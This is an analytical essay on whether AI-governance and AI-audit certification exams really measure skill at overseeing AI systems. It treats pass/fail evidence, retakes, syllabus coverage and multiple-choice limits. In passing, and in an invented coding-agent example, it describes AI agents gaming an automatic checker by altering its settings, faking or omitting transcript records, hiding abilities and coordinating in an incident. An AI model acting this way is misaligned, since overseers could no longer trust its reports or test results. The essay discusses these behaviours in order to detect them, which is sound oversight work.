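Exam bodies therefore use the third model, in which an exam measures certain critical competencies. Experts identify knowledge and skills that a practitioner would be likely to do harm without, and the exam tests a sample of them. Kane's example is contract law. A lawyer who doesn't know it puts clients at risk, although knowing it does not make anyone a good negotiator. Supporters of such an exam have to show that the knowledge is necessary, that the questions measure it, and that the pass mark is about right, but not that high scorers become better lawyers than low scorers who also passed. Most of the evidence for these three claims comes from surveys of practitioners and from experts' judgements of the content.

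This is a reasonable way to build an exam when nobody has a good criterion. However, the exam can include only competencies that are critical and that examiners can measure fairly within the format, and Kane acknowledges that the second condition favours knowledge and analysis over complex performance. In AI oversight, it favours testing whether candidates know the purpose of an impact assessment over testing whether they can find a faked entry in a million-token transcript, although the second ability may do more to prevent harm.

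The third model also requires extrapolation. If the knowledge is really necessary, people without it should do worse at work, and evidence could in principle refute that claim. Boulet makes a similar point about medical licensing. If the exams test what doctors need to know, there should be some positive relationship between scores and outcomes, even though the exams are not built to predict outcomes.

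### Why a fail is better evidence than a pass

In the third model, failing the exam supports a stronger conclusion than passing it. The competencies on the exam are necessary for good work but not sufficient, so a candidate who clearly lacks them will probably struggle, whatever their other strengths, but one who has them may still lack something else. Kane states this in both articles, and Case repeats it almost word for word. *Testing Basics*, a 2017 brief on the bar exam, likewise states that a pass does not ensure that a candidate is adequately prepared.

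Two imaginary candidates show how far this carries over to AI oversight. One is a compliance manager who knows every framework on the syllabus and can explain which duties fall on the company that builds a system and which on the company that uses it. But when she reads an AI agent's transcripts, she can't follow what the agent did and doesn't notice that a third of the records are missing. She passes the exam comfortably, and her result is accurate because she has the knowledge the exam measures. Her employer would be making a mistake, though, if it then put her in charge of investigating an incident.

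The other is an investigator who has spent years working out what AI agents did and why. He would have spotted the gaps in the first set of transcripts from OpenAI. But he has never had to learn the EU AI Act, so he gets most of the law questions wrong and fails. The fail is a fair warning if he works alone and has to decide whether an incident must go to a regulator, because his ignorance could do real damage there. It hardly matters if a compliance officer who knows the law works beside him. An employer who hired the manager instead of him to read transcripts would have chosen the worse candidate.

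The rule that a fail is better evidence than a pass holds only for jobs that actually require what the exam covers. That is a fairly safe assumption for lawyers, since a licence lets them take on almost any legal problem. AI oversight is divided among people with very different skills, so "required" has to mean required for a particular role or for the team as a whole. The investigator's gap is also easier to close than the manager's. IAPP's recommended minimum of 30 hours' study might well get the investigator through a second attempt, but it would probably not teach the manager to read transcripts.

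### False passes and retakes

Suppose that 1,000 people take an exam and 600 of them have adequate knowledge of its subject. Of these 600, 90% pass, and so do 20% of the other 400, through luck or skill at taking tests. So 540 people with adequate knowledge pass, along with 80 who lack it. Of these 620 people, 87% have adequate knowledge, compared with 60% of everyone who took the exam. This is a good result by the standards of most tests.

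The share of passers who have adequate knowledge depends heavily on who takes the exam. If only 300 of the 1,000 had adequate knowledge, 270 of them would pass the same exam, but so would 140 of the others, and the share would drop to 66%. Because ISACA restricts entry, a pass in its exam may be more trustworthy than a pass in an equally good exam open to anyone.

People with adequate knowledge may still not be competent overseers. Suppose that, of the original 1,000 entrants, half of the 600 with adequate knowledge can also do the practical work of oversight, that nobody without the knowledge can, and that practical ability makes no difference to the exam result. Then 300 entrants are competent, including 270 of the 620 who pass (44%) and 30 of the 380 who fail (8%). The exam is useful because an employer who picked at random would get a competent overseer 44% of the time from those who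 passed, compared with 30% from all entrants. A fail nearly rules out competence, but someone who passes is still slightly more likely to be incompetent than competent.

A fail is strong evidence against competence here because we assumed that the knowledge is necessary for the work. Suppose instead that 100 of the 400 people without adequate knowledge can do the work anyway, as the investigator can. Then 47% of those who pass are competent, as are 29% of those who fail. A fail still makes competence less likely, but an employer who rejected everyone who failed would turn away 110 competent people.

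Retakes add false passes. Margolis and colleagues cite earlier research in which the rate of false passes rose when only repeat candidates sat an exam. The invented figures show why if we assume that everyone who fails tries again, up to three attempts in all, and that each attempt is independent of the others.

| Attempt at which they pass | With adequate knowledge | False passes | Share adequate |
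|---|---|---|---|
| First | 540 | 80 | 87% |
| Second | 54 | 64 | 46% |
| Third | 5 | 51 | under 10% |
| All passers | 599 | 195 | 75% |

Most of the good candidates pass on their first attempt, so later attempts consist mainly of people who should fail, and a fifth of them pass each time. Overall, the share of passers with adequate knowledge falls from 87% to about 75%. In this example, someone who passed on the third attempt is much less likely to have adequate knowledge than someone who passed on the first, but both hold the same credential. An employer may therefore find it useful to ask how many attempts a candidate needed.

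A final fail, though, becomes more informative. About 205 people fail all three times, and on average fewer than one of them has adequate knowledge.

ISACA's limit of four attempts in twelve months would lower the share to about 72% on the same assumptions. IAPP sells retakes at a discount, and its handbook sets no maximum number. If there were no limit and candidates never gave up, everyone would eventually pass and the share would return to its pre-exam level of 60%.

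Real retakes are probably less damaging than this. People study between attempts, and IAPP helps them by reporting their percentage in each section, so some who pass on the second try deserve to. The attempts are also not independent, since a candidate who knows nothing about data protection law will likely still know nothing about it a week later. Both effects reduce false passes, but candidates who remember questions from an earlier attempt increase them. Exam bodies could average a candidate's scores or raise the pass mark for later attempts, but Margolis and colleagues note that holding some candidates to a higher mark than others could be challenged legally.

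### From exam scores to skill at oversight

The invented figures above took for granted how practical skill relates to knowledge. A correlation describes that relationship without a sharp line between the able and the unable. It runs from 0, when exam scores and skill are unrelated, to 1, when either fixes the other exactly. (It can also be negative, but nobody would sell such an exam.)

Let X be a candidate's exam score and Y their skill at oversight, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average. If the two are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and that the link between them is a straight line with random scatter, then

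Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z

where r is the correlation and Z, another bell curve, is everything that affects skill and has nothing to do with the exam. Plot X against Z for a large number of people and the points form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre. The people in the top half on the exam fill the half of the cloud where X is above zero, which is an angle of π radians. The people in the top half on skill fill another half, tilted away from the first. The two halves overlap in an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing the overlap by π gives the chance that someone in the top half on the exam is also in the top half on skill:

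1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This figure is 53% with a correlation of 0.1, 60% with 0.3, and 67% with 0.5, compared with 50% by chance. Reaching the 87% in the earlier example, which was about knowledge and not skill, would require a correlation of about 0.92.

How useful the 60% figure is depends on the alternative. An employer who hires ten people from the top half on the exam can expect six to be above average at oversight instead of five. That is a gain at very little cost for a large employer with no other information about candidates, but a 40% chance of choosing someone below average is not reassuring for a hospital appointing one person to watch one system.

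A tougher pass mark would not help much either. With a correlation of 0.3, passing only the top tenth of candidates would raise the chance that someone who passes has above-average skill from 60% to about 71%. It would also fail about 86% of the people whose skill is above average. Kane also warns that when an exam covers only part of what good work requires, being better at that part does not necessarily mean doing better work.

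Nobody knows the correlation for any exam in AI oversight. Correlations between exams help little, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Boulet discusses a study of US osteopathic medical students in which scores on one set of exams explained between 24% and 46% of the variance in scores on a licensing exam, or correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. The same organisation built all of these exams in the same way, with overlapping content, and Boulet regards the result as weak evidence of validity. Scores on a multiple-choice exam are unlikely to correlate more closely with performance over six days of reading transcripts than with scores on another multiple-choice exam.

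The language model results call for similar caution. Across the ten models, Witherspoon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between scores on the AIGP practice exam and scores on a practice exam in US privacy law. Without one weak model that did badly on both, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.73. Both exams also come from the same publisher.

### The missing comparison of passers with failers

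The obvious way to test whether a pass shows competence is to compare the work of people who passed with the work of people who failed. Margolis and colleagues call this the gold standard for professional exams. It is impossible for a licence, because people who fail are not allowed to practise. Kane, Case and Boulet all raise this problem. Researchers can study only those who passed, and the narrow range of scores in that group makes any relationship between score and skill look weaker than it is. If the correlation were 0.5 among all candidates and only the top half passed, even a perfectly conducted study of those who passed would find a correlation of about 0.33.

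This obstacle doesn't apply to AI oversight, where certification is voluntary. Someone who fails the AIGP can continue governing AI systems, and a researcher could compare their work with that of a colleague who passed. Medical researchers have compared certified and uncertified specialists in this way. There appears to be no published study of how AIGP holders perform at work, let alone one that compares them with people who failed. The closest is the paper on language models, which includes no human candidates. A study of the AAIA is even less likely to exist yet, since that exam is newer.

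Such a study would not need to be large. If the correlation between exam scores and skill were 0.3, about 60% of the top half on the exam and 40% of the bottom half would have above-average skill. With about 100 people in each half, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance.

Making the comparison fair is harder. Most people without the certification never sat the exam, and those who chose to may be more ambitious or have richer employers. A study would therefore need the records of people who tried and failed, which only the certifying bodies hold. It would also need a separate measure of competence. Serious AI failures are rare, and when a team misses one, it is difficult to say whose fault it was. Supervisors' ratings are easier to get, but supervisors may rate people higher just because they know they are certified.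 Margolis and colleagues report Kane's later view that a correlation with another measure requires a second validity argument, for that measure.

These are reasons to design the study carefully, but they apply about as strongly in medicine, where researchers went ahead. There is also some reason to do it soon. If employers start requiring a certification, people who fail will stop getting the jobs, and the comparison will be impossible, as it is for lawyers. ISC2's pilot exam in December 2026 is a good opportunity because many of those who do badly will presumably keep working in security. If ISC2 kept everyone's scores, and a year later had their work assessed by people who did not know the results, it could find out what the exam predicts before many employers rely on it.

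## Whether the exams cover the work, and for how long

Nobody has compared the work of people who pass these exams with that of people who fail, so the case for the exams depends mainly on their content. An exam has content validity to the extent that its questions fairly sample a job, or the knowledge the job requires. Exam bodies try to find out what the job involves through a practice analysis.

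### How a practice analysis works

A practice analysis usually starts with a panel of practitioners, who define the role and list its tasks and the knowledge each task requires. The exam body sends this list to a much larger group, who rate each item. Experts then turn the ratings into an exam blueprint, the published plan of how many questions come from each subject area. ISC2 (2024) describes such a process, with workshops and surveys, which it typically repeats every three years.

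In *IAPP releases Job Task Analysis Survey results*, Tierney reports some results from a survey of more than 1,000 holders of IAPP's privacy management certification, who rated how important each topic was and how often they dealt with it. Responding to a privacy incident came first for importance, with 61% calling it critical, but it was not among the five topics that people most often dealt with daily. Information security practices came first for daily use, with 41% dealing with them every day. Tierney points out that something can be integral to the role even if a person does it only once.

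An exam body therefore has to decide how to combine the two ratings. Suppose practitioners rate policy drafting 3 out of 5 for importance and 4 for frequency, and rate investigating a serious AI incident 5 for importance and 1 for frequency. Multiplying the ratings gives policy drafting 12 and incident investigation 5, which would justify more than twice as many questions on policy as on incidents. Using importance alone would favour incidents by 5 to 3. The choice matters a good deal in AI oversight because some of the tasks that do most to prevent harm are rare.

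Who is surveyed also matters. Everyone in the privacy survey already held the certification. Surveying only holders is a convenient way to reach practitioners in an established profession, but in a new one it is somewhat circular, because holders studied the syllabus to pass and may rate its topics highly for that reason. It also leaves out experienced overseers who never took the exam.

### What IAPP and ISACA disclose

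IAPP says in its general handbook that its exam boards turn large surveys of qualified professionals into a body of knowledge, its name for a syllabus. Its description of the AIGP process sounds more like consultation with experts. According to its 2024 AIGP handbook, IAPP developed the syllabus with the advisory board of its AI Governance Center. When IAPP released the first version in 2023, its certification director, Doug Forman, said volunteers had made it possible to finish "much more quickly than we normally would". The contributors came from privacy, law, ethics, computer science and other fields, and IBM staff commented on drafts.

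The AIGP appears to have no published practice survey. Tierney describes these surveys as a requirement of accreditation, and the AIGP is not accredited. However, IAPP's *Exam Development Advisory Boards* lists feedback on such surveys among the duties of all its boards, and gives three years as the usual interval between surveys. The AIGP exam will be three years old in March 2027, so a survey may be coming.

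Until then, much depends on the exam board. IAPP's *AIGP Exam Development Board* lists 25 members, about half of whom work in privacy or law. Only one job title mentions modelling. Titles are a rough guide to what people know, and several members lead AI governance at large companies. Still, a board with more people who test AI systems for a living might well have written a different syllabus. Board members must also hold the certification, which adds to the circularity.

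ISACA discloses even less about the AAIA. For its older audit certification, CISA, ISACA periodically conducts a practice analysis that serves as the exam's blueprint, and question writers must assign each new question to a topic and a task from it. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists topics, tasks and percentages but doesn't explain where they came from. *What is covered on the AAIR exam?*, the outline for ISACA's AI risk certification, comes closest to an explanation, crediting "extensive research, feedback and validation" from experts and industry leaders. ISACA may have done this work well, but outsiders can't check without knowing how many people were surveyed, what their jobs were and what ratings they gave.

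### What the AIGP covers

The AIGP syllabus has four domains, divided into 13 competencies. Each competency contains several "performance indicators", which are specific tasks or abilities. IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025) gives a minimum and maximum number of questions for each domain. The minimums add up to 77 and the maximums to 93, and the midpoint of 85 matches the number of scored questions.

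Version 2.1, in force since 2 February 2026, has the same structure. According to IAPP, it uses the word "system" more widely and adds some examples. It also broadens the competency on the EU AI Act to cover AI-specific laws in general.

Two competencies cover most of the oversight work. III.C, on releasing, monitoring and maintaining a system, has 8 to 10 questions, and IV.C, on governing its deployment and use, has 9 to 11. Together they account for 17 to 21 of the 85 questions, or 20% to 25%. A separate domain on law, standards and frameworks has 19 to 23 questions.

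But only part of III.C and IV.C is about examining or stopping a system. Together they have 13 indicators, including ones on documentation, public disclosures and external communication plans. IAPP does not say how it divides a competency's questions among the indicators. If it divides them evenly, about six questions are on continuous monitoring and periodic checks such as audits and red-teaming, and about three are on why incidents happen and how to deactivate a system. Competency III.B, on data, training and testing, might add three more. That makes roughly 12 of the 85 questions, or 14%.

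A candidate could get all 21 questions in III.C and IV.C wrong and still pass. If the AIGP had the same pass mark as the fictional exam in IAPP's general handbook, two-thirds of the questions, a candidate would need 57 correct answers, which could all come from the other 64 questions.

An employer might ask to see a candidate's percentage for each section, but a section score is much less reliable than the total. The deployment domain has about 23 questions. If the whole exam has a reliability of 0.79, as roughly estimated earlier, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.5 for a section that short, so a low mark there could easily be bad luck.

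The AIGP syllabus barely covers misaligned behaviour. The 2025 text includes "misalignment with objectives" as one example in a list of risks candidates should be able to identify. It does not mention systems that cheat on tasks, hide their abilities or recognise when they are being tested, nor does it mention how to read an AI agent's transcripts. A question writer could fit such topics under monitoring or incidents, but a candidate who studied the syllabus would have little reason to expect them.

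### What the AAIA covers

The AAIA is closer to the work of oversight. Of its 90 questions, about 30 cover AI governance and risk (33%), 41 cover AI operations (46%), and 19 cover AI auditing tools and techniques (21%). The operations domain has seven subtopics, including the supervision of AI systems, testing techniques and incident response. If the operations questions are divided evenly among the subtopics, these three account for about 18. Adding the auditing domain brings the total to about 37 questions, or 41% of the exam.

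That figure is probably too generous, because the auditing domain covers both how to audit an AI system and how to use AI to make an audit faster. Being good at summarising documents with a chatbot may not make an auditor any better at examining one.

| Oversight task | Nearest AIGP content | Nearest AAIA content |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an evaluation | Testing during development; readiness for release; periodic checks of performance and safety | Testing techniques; evaluating algorithms and models |
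| Spotting misaligned behaviour in records | Continuous monitoring; working out why incidents happen | Supervision of outputs and decisions; incident response |
| Auditing a deployment | Audits, as one example of a periodic check | Audit planning, sampling, evidence and reports |

Ten of the 23 tasks in ISACA's outline are about evaluating an organisation's policies or management programmes, such as those for change management, privacy and identity. This is normal audit work, and it can find real weaknesses, such as a hospital having no process for recording software updates. But a hospital could have every process in place and still use a tool that misses bleeds on scans from one scanner. ISACA's outline does not mention misaligned behaviour either.

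### Actions in the syllabus and levels in the exam

IAPP writes much of the AIGP syllabus as a list of things people do. All 13 indicators in III.C and IV.C begin with action verbs. For example, an AI governance professional should "conduct continuous monitoring" and create and implement controls to deactivate a system. But in the law domain, all 17 indicators in the 2025 text begin with "understand".

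IAPP explains that the verbs indicate how complex the questions are, and links them to Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks educational objectives in six levels, from lowest to highest: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. IAPP says its questions mostly focus on "the remember/understand and apply/analyze levels", the lower four. A verb such as "create" therefore indicates a level that most of the questions don't reach.

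The mismatch is smaller than it seems, because the lower four levels include more than recall. IAPP's chart lists "operate" and "interpret" under apply, and "examine" and "test" under analyse. A question can describe a hospital's monitoring results and have the candidate choose the best next step, which requires some analysis. But the candidate would not have set up the monitoring or found the worrying result among thousands of ordinary ones. The three sample questions in IAPP's 2026 study guide are all close to recall, although three are too few to represent an exam.

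Of ISACA's 23 tasks, 21 begin with "evaluate", which is the second-highest level in Bloom's scheme and means justifying a decision. How well ISACA writes the questions determines whether a candidate can do this in 100 seconds with four options to choose from. The wording of a syllabus is evidence of what the exam body intended to test rather than of what candidates do in the exam.

### The case for a broad exam

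IAPP could fairly reply that the AIGP is an exam in governance. Somebody has to know which laws apply to a system, who may approve it, what the contract with the supplier allows and whom to tell after an incident. Even an excellent technical inspector can't make up for a company where nobody knows these things. By that standard, it is reasonable for a quarter of an exam's questions to cover law, and an exam made up mostly of reading transcripts would not represent the job well.

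Some evidence supports this view of the job. IAPP's own skills research found eight types of work in AI governance, only some of them technical. *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic 2025* (2025) shows that AI governance departments report most often to the general counsel or head of legal (23%), followed by the chief executive (17%) and the chief information officer (14%). However, 23% is well short of a majority, and reporting lines don't show what a department's staff do.

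IAPP moved further in this direction in 2025. Its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* lists what it removed from the syllabus, including the history of AI and "content deemed too technical and not tied to governance". IAPP said it wanted to focus on practical responsibilities that professionals face daily. That focus is sensible for a governance exam, but it tends to exclude rare technical failures, which an overseer most needs to recognise.

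The defence works if people read a pass as evidence about governance. The questions can cover AI governance fairly but still be a poor sample of AI oversight, just as a good exam in hospital management would be little evidence that someone can read scans. But the defence doesn't support IAPP's broader claim that a holder can ensure safety and trust. IAPP should either include more questions on finding faults or drop that claim.

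### Studying a practice that has not settled

A practice analysis assumes that a practice already exists. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) reviewed research on one kind of AI audit, which examines how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with the people and organisation around them, and with other systems. It covered 58 documents selected from 4,259. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed or conceptualised an audit method rather than applying an existing one. The documents contained more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

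The documents also disagreed about who should do the auditing. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did usually left out the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. Two-thirds described audits shared among several roles. In one radiology example, a radiologist and a data scientist were to spend hours together reading every case in which the AI had failed. Davis and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where outside auditors must complete specified training.

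In some of the studies, researchers also confused the model with the system. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of skin cancer classifiers that was presented as an assessment of AI systems but measured only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of real cancers detected. If researchers disagree about what counts as auditing a system, a survey that asks auditors how often they do it, without defining it, will collect answers about different activities.

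An average can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose half of the people surveyed rate reading an agent's transcripts as critical (5) and the other half rate it as unimportant (1). The average is 3, the same as if everyone had chosen the middle answer. The two halves are doing different jobs with the same title, and an exam built on the average would suit neither job.

The review is not conclusive evidence that AI auditing as a whole is unsettled. Its database searches date from November 2024, and it is weighted towards academic work, where researchers are rewarded for new methods, rather than the routine practice of audit firms. Auditors inside companies may agree with each other more than researchers do. Still, the review found that the field was growing quickly, with the largest share of the documents dating from 2024, and there is little reason to think that everyone settled on a common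 method right afterwards.

A practice analysis could still be useful if its scope were narrower. Some knowledge is useful in almost any version of the job, such as how to read an accuracy figure when the condition being detected is rare, or why auditors should not check their own work. An exam body could test this common core, publish how much practitioners disagreed about the rest, and survey different roles separately. ISC2's surveys for its new AI security exam, with 10,000 volunteers, are large enough to do this.

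Even a perfect survey would only describe what people do, which in a young field may differ from what works. If few auditors read transcripts because companies won't provide them, a survey will record that transcript reading is rare. An exam body could address this by also collecting known failures and asking what an overseer would have needed to know to catch each one. Based on the investigation of OpenAI's agents, for instance, it would include checking for missing and faked records, even if few people now do it.

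### How quickly the content ages

When IAPP released the first AIGP syllabus in 2023, it planned to review the syllabus every six months. It now reviews it once a year and changes about 10% to 15% of each version of the exam. At that rate, replacing every question would take roughly seven to ten years. Much of the material goes out of date slowly, which makes this pace less worrying. For example, a question about the purpose of an impact assessment will probably still be valid in 2030.

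Questions about AI law can age much faster. In 2025 IAPP removed emerging laws from its exam, which should have made the exam more stable, but adopted laws change too. For example, a question about AI literacy may need a different answer after the 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act. An annual review can deal with this fairly well, because experts can withdraw a question once they know its answer is wrong.

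Missing topics are harder to notice. IAPP approved version 2.1 in September 2025, before the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and METR's review of Anthropic's models and automated AI research later that year. An overseer now has more reason to ask whether agents are coordinating, whether their records are genuine, and how much of a developer's research its own models are doing.

IAPP could write questions on all of this under the existing indicators on monitoring and incidents, which are very broad. But it needs time to write and analyse new questions, and it announces updates at least 90 days in advance. If it keeps to its usual February date, an exam updated to reflect the July incident will appear more than six months after it. Adding questions on every event would also be a mistake, since some will turn out to matter little. IAPP has to choose between an exam that covers only what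 has settled and one that goes out of date quickly. It leaned towards settled material in 2025, when it dropped a whole domain on "ongoing issues and concerns".

ISACA's usual cycle is longer. Associations Now's *Technology Association Speeds Up Certification Update* (2018) reports that ISACA typically updated its certifications every five years, but revised a practical cybersecurity exam after three because that field moved faster. On the old five-year schedule, an exam introduced in 2025 would not get a full revision until 2030, though ISACA may well revise the AAIA sooner.

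Updating an exam doesn't update the knowledge of people who have already passed it, so both associations rely on continuing education to keep them current. ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* sets a minimum of ten hours of AI education a year, about the same as the 20 credits per two-year term in IAPP's 2024 rules. An AIGP holder could earn all 20 at two conferences. Holders may learn from these hours, but the credits show only that they attended, and they can choose sessions on subjects they already know.

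IAPP's 2024 rules also require the credits to match the syllabus. This prevents people from claiming credit for irrelevant courses, but it ties continuing education to a document that may be out of date. A workshop on tampered transcripts would probably count as monitoring, but a holder who looked to the syllabus for topics would be unlikely to think of taking one.

Medicine has tried testing certified doctors' knowledge at regular intervals, which at least checks whether they have kept learning since their exam. Neither AI exam has an equivalent. Someone who passed the AIGP in January 2026, just before version 2.1 took effect, can keep the certification indefinitely without answering a question about AI agents. An employer should therefore ask when a holder passed and what they have worked on since.

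## What multiple-choice questions can and cannot measure

A multiple-choice exam can cover the right topics and still measure the wrong ability if choosing among four answers requires different skills from doing the work. Critics have made this complaint about exams in many professions. The format has remained in use for about a century despite the criticism, partly because the alternatives also have serious faults.

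### Building a good question

A well-made question describes a situation, asks one thing about it, and offers one best answer among several that are wrong or clearly worse. Each wrong answer, or distractor, should attract people with a particular gap in their knowledge, since a distractor that nobody would choose only makes guessing easier. Writers also try to avoid giving clues, such as a right answer that is longer and more carefully qualified than the others. A common rule of thumb is that someone who knows the subject should be able to answer with the options covered.

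Here is an invented question about a suspicious evaluation result:

> A company evaluates an AI coding agent on 200 faulty programs. The agent tries to repair each program, and an automatic checker decides whether the repair works. The previous version of the agent passed on 122 programs. The new version passed on 194 and took less than half as long. What should the reviewer do first?
>
> A. Approve the new version, because it passed on more than 90% of the programs
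>
> B. Read a sample of the agent's transcripts to see how it got the programs to pass
>
> C. Repeat the test with 1,000 programs to get a more precise result
>
> D. Ask the developer whether the agent trained on the test programs

The best answer is B. The agent may have become much better, or it may have found a way to pass the checker without repairing anything, and reading the transcripts is the quickest way to find out. Option A attracts people who take a score at face value. Option C attracts people who know some statistics, but if the agent is fooling the checker, a larger test will only measure the wrong thing more precisely. Option D is sensible but addresses only one possible explanation. A candidate who had memorised a definition of evaluation would still have to think about this case.

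The main advantage of multiple-choice questions is that a candidate can answer many of them in a short time. The AIGP and AAIA exams allow for about 36 an hour, so luck in the choice of topics matters less than with two or three essays. By the Spearman–Brown formula and Kane's figures, the written paper of the US bar exam would have to be almost four times as long to be as reliable as the multiple-choice questions.

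Multiple-choice questions can also be marked more consistently than essays. Two people marking the same essay may disagree, and fluent prose may sway either of them, whereas a computer applies the same key to everyone. The exam can still be unfair in other ways. For example, a slow reader may lose marks on a long scenario for reasons unrelated to oversight.

On an exam with 85 four-option questions and a pass mark of 57, someone who guessed every answer would score about 21 on average and have practically no chance of passing. Guessing still lowers the standard, because a candidate who knew 48 answers and guessed the other 37 would reach 57 on average. A pass mark of 67% would therefore require knowing only about 56% of the answers.

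### Multiple choice compared with written answers

If written answers measured something quite different from multiple choice, people who did well on one would often do badly on the other. But luck affects both scores, which lowers the correlation between them. Even if the two parts of the bar exam measured the same ability, their reliabilities of about 0.9 and 0.7 would limit the correlation to about 0.79, the square root of 0.9 × 0.7. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by that limit.

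Michael Rodriguez (2003), in *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, combined 56 corrected correlations between multiple-choice and written test scores from 29 studies. When both tests used the same questions, with and without options, the average correlation was close to 1. It was lower when the written questions were different, particularly when they were essays. What a question requires of the candidate therefore seems to matter more than whether it comes with options. For example, drafting an incident report in an essay requires organisation and clear writing, while answering a multiple-choice question about incident reports does not.

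A good scenario also seems to change how candidates think. In *Do Short Cases Elicit Different Thinking Processes than Factual Knowledge Questions Do?* (2001), Lambert Schuwirth and colleagues had people think aloud while they answered medical questions. Short cases tended to make them weigh several pieces of information, while factual questions led more directly to an answer from memory. This is good evidence that multiple choice can test some judgement. Whether a particular exam does so depends on its questions, and recall questions are much easier to write.

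### Recognising a problem and finding one

A question tells the candidate that there is something to answer, and the options suggest what it might be. Testing specialists call this cueing. In the invented example, the question puts the old and new results side by side, mentions the time saved, and offers reading the transcripts as a possible next step. A reviewer at work might get the same case as a file that opens with a total, 194 passes out of 200, followed by 200 rows like these:

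| Program | Result | Minutes | Files changed by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 041 | Pass | 9 | invoice_totals |
| 042 | Pass | 1 | checker_settings |
| 043 | Pass | 7 | date_parser, calendar |
| 044 | Fail | 14 | cache |
| 045 | Pass | 1 | checker_settings |
| 046 | Pass | 8 | currency |

On programs 042 and 045, the agent took a minute and changed only the checker's settings. It may have switched off the checks it was going to fail, or it may have corrected a mistake in the settings, so the reviewer would need to open the file before drawing a conclusion. But the table doesn't mark these rows as important, and a reviewer who is pleased with the total, or who has nine other files to review that afternoon, may never look at them.

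Cueing can make a group of candidates look much more able than it is. Suppose that 30 of 100 candidates would have noticed the two rows without help. Of the other 70, 35 recognise the right answer among the options and 35 guess, about nine of them correctly. In all, about 74 candidates get the question right, and about 44 of them would have missed the problem at work.

Defenders of the format can reply that an exam doesn't need to reproduce the difficulty of the work as long as it ranks people correctly. If the 30 who would have noticed the rows also do best on the rest of the exam, they will still score near the top, and the exam body can raise the pass mark to allow for the help everyone else gets from the options. The correlations Rodriguez collected partly support this reply, since removing the options barely changed the ranking.

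However, candidates who wrote their own answers were still given a question, so these studies can't show whether people who answer questions well also notice problems that nobody has pointed out. Noticing such problems may depend on patience with dull records or a suspicious temperament, and an exam with a question every 100 seconds gives candidates little chance to use either. The ranking argument is therefore stronger for skill at deciding what to do about a known problem than for skill at finding one.

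Exam bodies can also reduce cueing. They can include scenarios in which nothing is wrong and the best answer is to carry on, so that candidates can't assume a fault. They can also show the six rows and let the candidate select any number of rows that need a closer look. A computer can still mark this, and it would test a reviewer better than the original question. But six rows are much easier to search than 200, and the candidate still knows it is an exam.

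### Miller's pyramid

In *The Assessment of Clinical Skills/Competence/Performance* (1990), the American medical educator George Miller classified tests in a well-known pyramid with four levels. From bottom to top, the levels test whether a person "knows" the relevant facts, "knows how" to use them, "shows how" in a demonstration, and "does" the work in ordinary practice.

In the coding agent example, someone at the "knows" level can explain that AI systems sometimes satisfy a checker without doing the task. Someone at the "knows how" level can choose option B. Someone at the "shows how" level can find the changed settings in a full set of records while an examiner watches. Someone at the "does" level finds them during ordinary work, when nobody has suggested that anything is wrong. Multiple-choice questions can test only the lower two levels. Testing the third requires candidates to do the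 work or a simulation of it.

The associations' claims fall at different levels of this pyramid. IAPP claims that an AIGP holder has a fundamental understanding of AI governance, which belongs at the bottom, where multiple-choice questions work well. It also claims that the holder can ensure safety and trust, which belongs at the top.

Still, the pyramid classifies tests by what they observe, not by how well they predict performance. We need evidence to tell whether people who know how to do a task can also show that they can do it, and the answer may differ between professions. A test higher on the pyramid can predict performance less well than a lower one if it is unreliable enough. The bedside assessments that Kane describes involved real patients but were very unreliable. An employer could easily learn more from a hundred questions about what to do than from one such observation.

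The higher levels also depend on the lower ones. A reviewer who doesn't know that agents can tamper with a checker has little reason to care about a changed settings file. An exam that tests the bottom level of the pyramid can therefore still screen out some people who are not ready for the work.

### Questions on which experts disagree

A multiple-choice question needs a best answer that experts accept, and option D shows how easily a writer can fail to provide one. If the agent had trained on the test programs, it could have remembered the repairs, which would also explain the higher score and the shorter time. An expert who thought this explanation was more likely might choose D over B. The writer could fix the question by adding that a contractor wrote the programs last week and kept them secret. But ruling out memorised answers is part of the reviewer's job, so the revised question would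 test less of that job.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones, and measures how much experts agree on this difficult judgement. Its answer key comes from the opinions of ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. An exam body that wanted to test judgement in this field would need to build a similar answer key.

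An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To check a researcher's preference between two proposals, Baig and colleagues compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined that discussion.

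At first, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that experts agree with the key on these 77% of the time.

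The two proposals in a pair often had different reviewers, so Baig and colleagues had to improvise to get that estimate. They took a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. A more usual method counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. It gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

An expert who agreed with the key 77% of the time would get about 69 questions right on a 90-question exam of this kind. The missing 21 marks would not necessarily be the expert's mistakes. Suppose that every pair does have a better proposal, and that each researcher picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

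p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

which gives p ≈ 0.87. On these assumptions, a key based on one researcher's opinion would be wrong on about 13% of the questions, and a candidate who was always right would lose marks on all of them.

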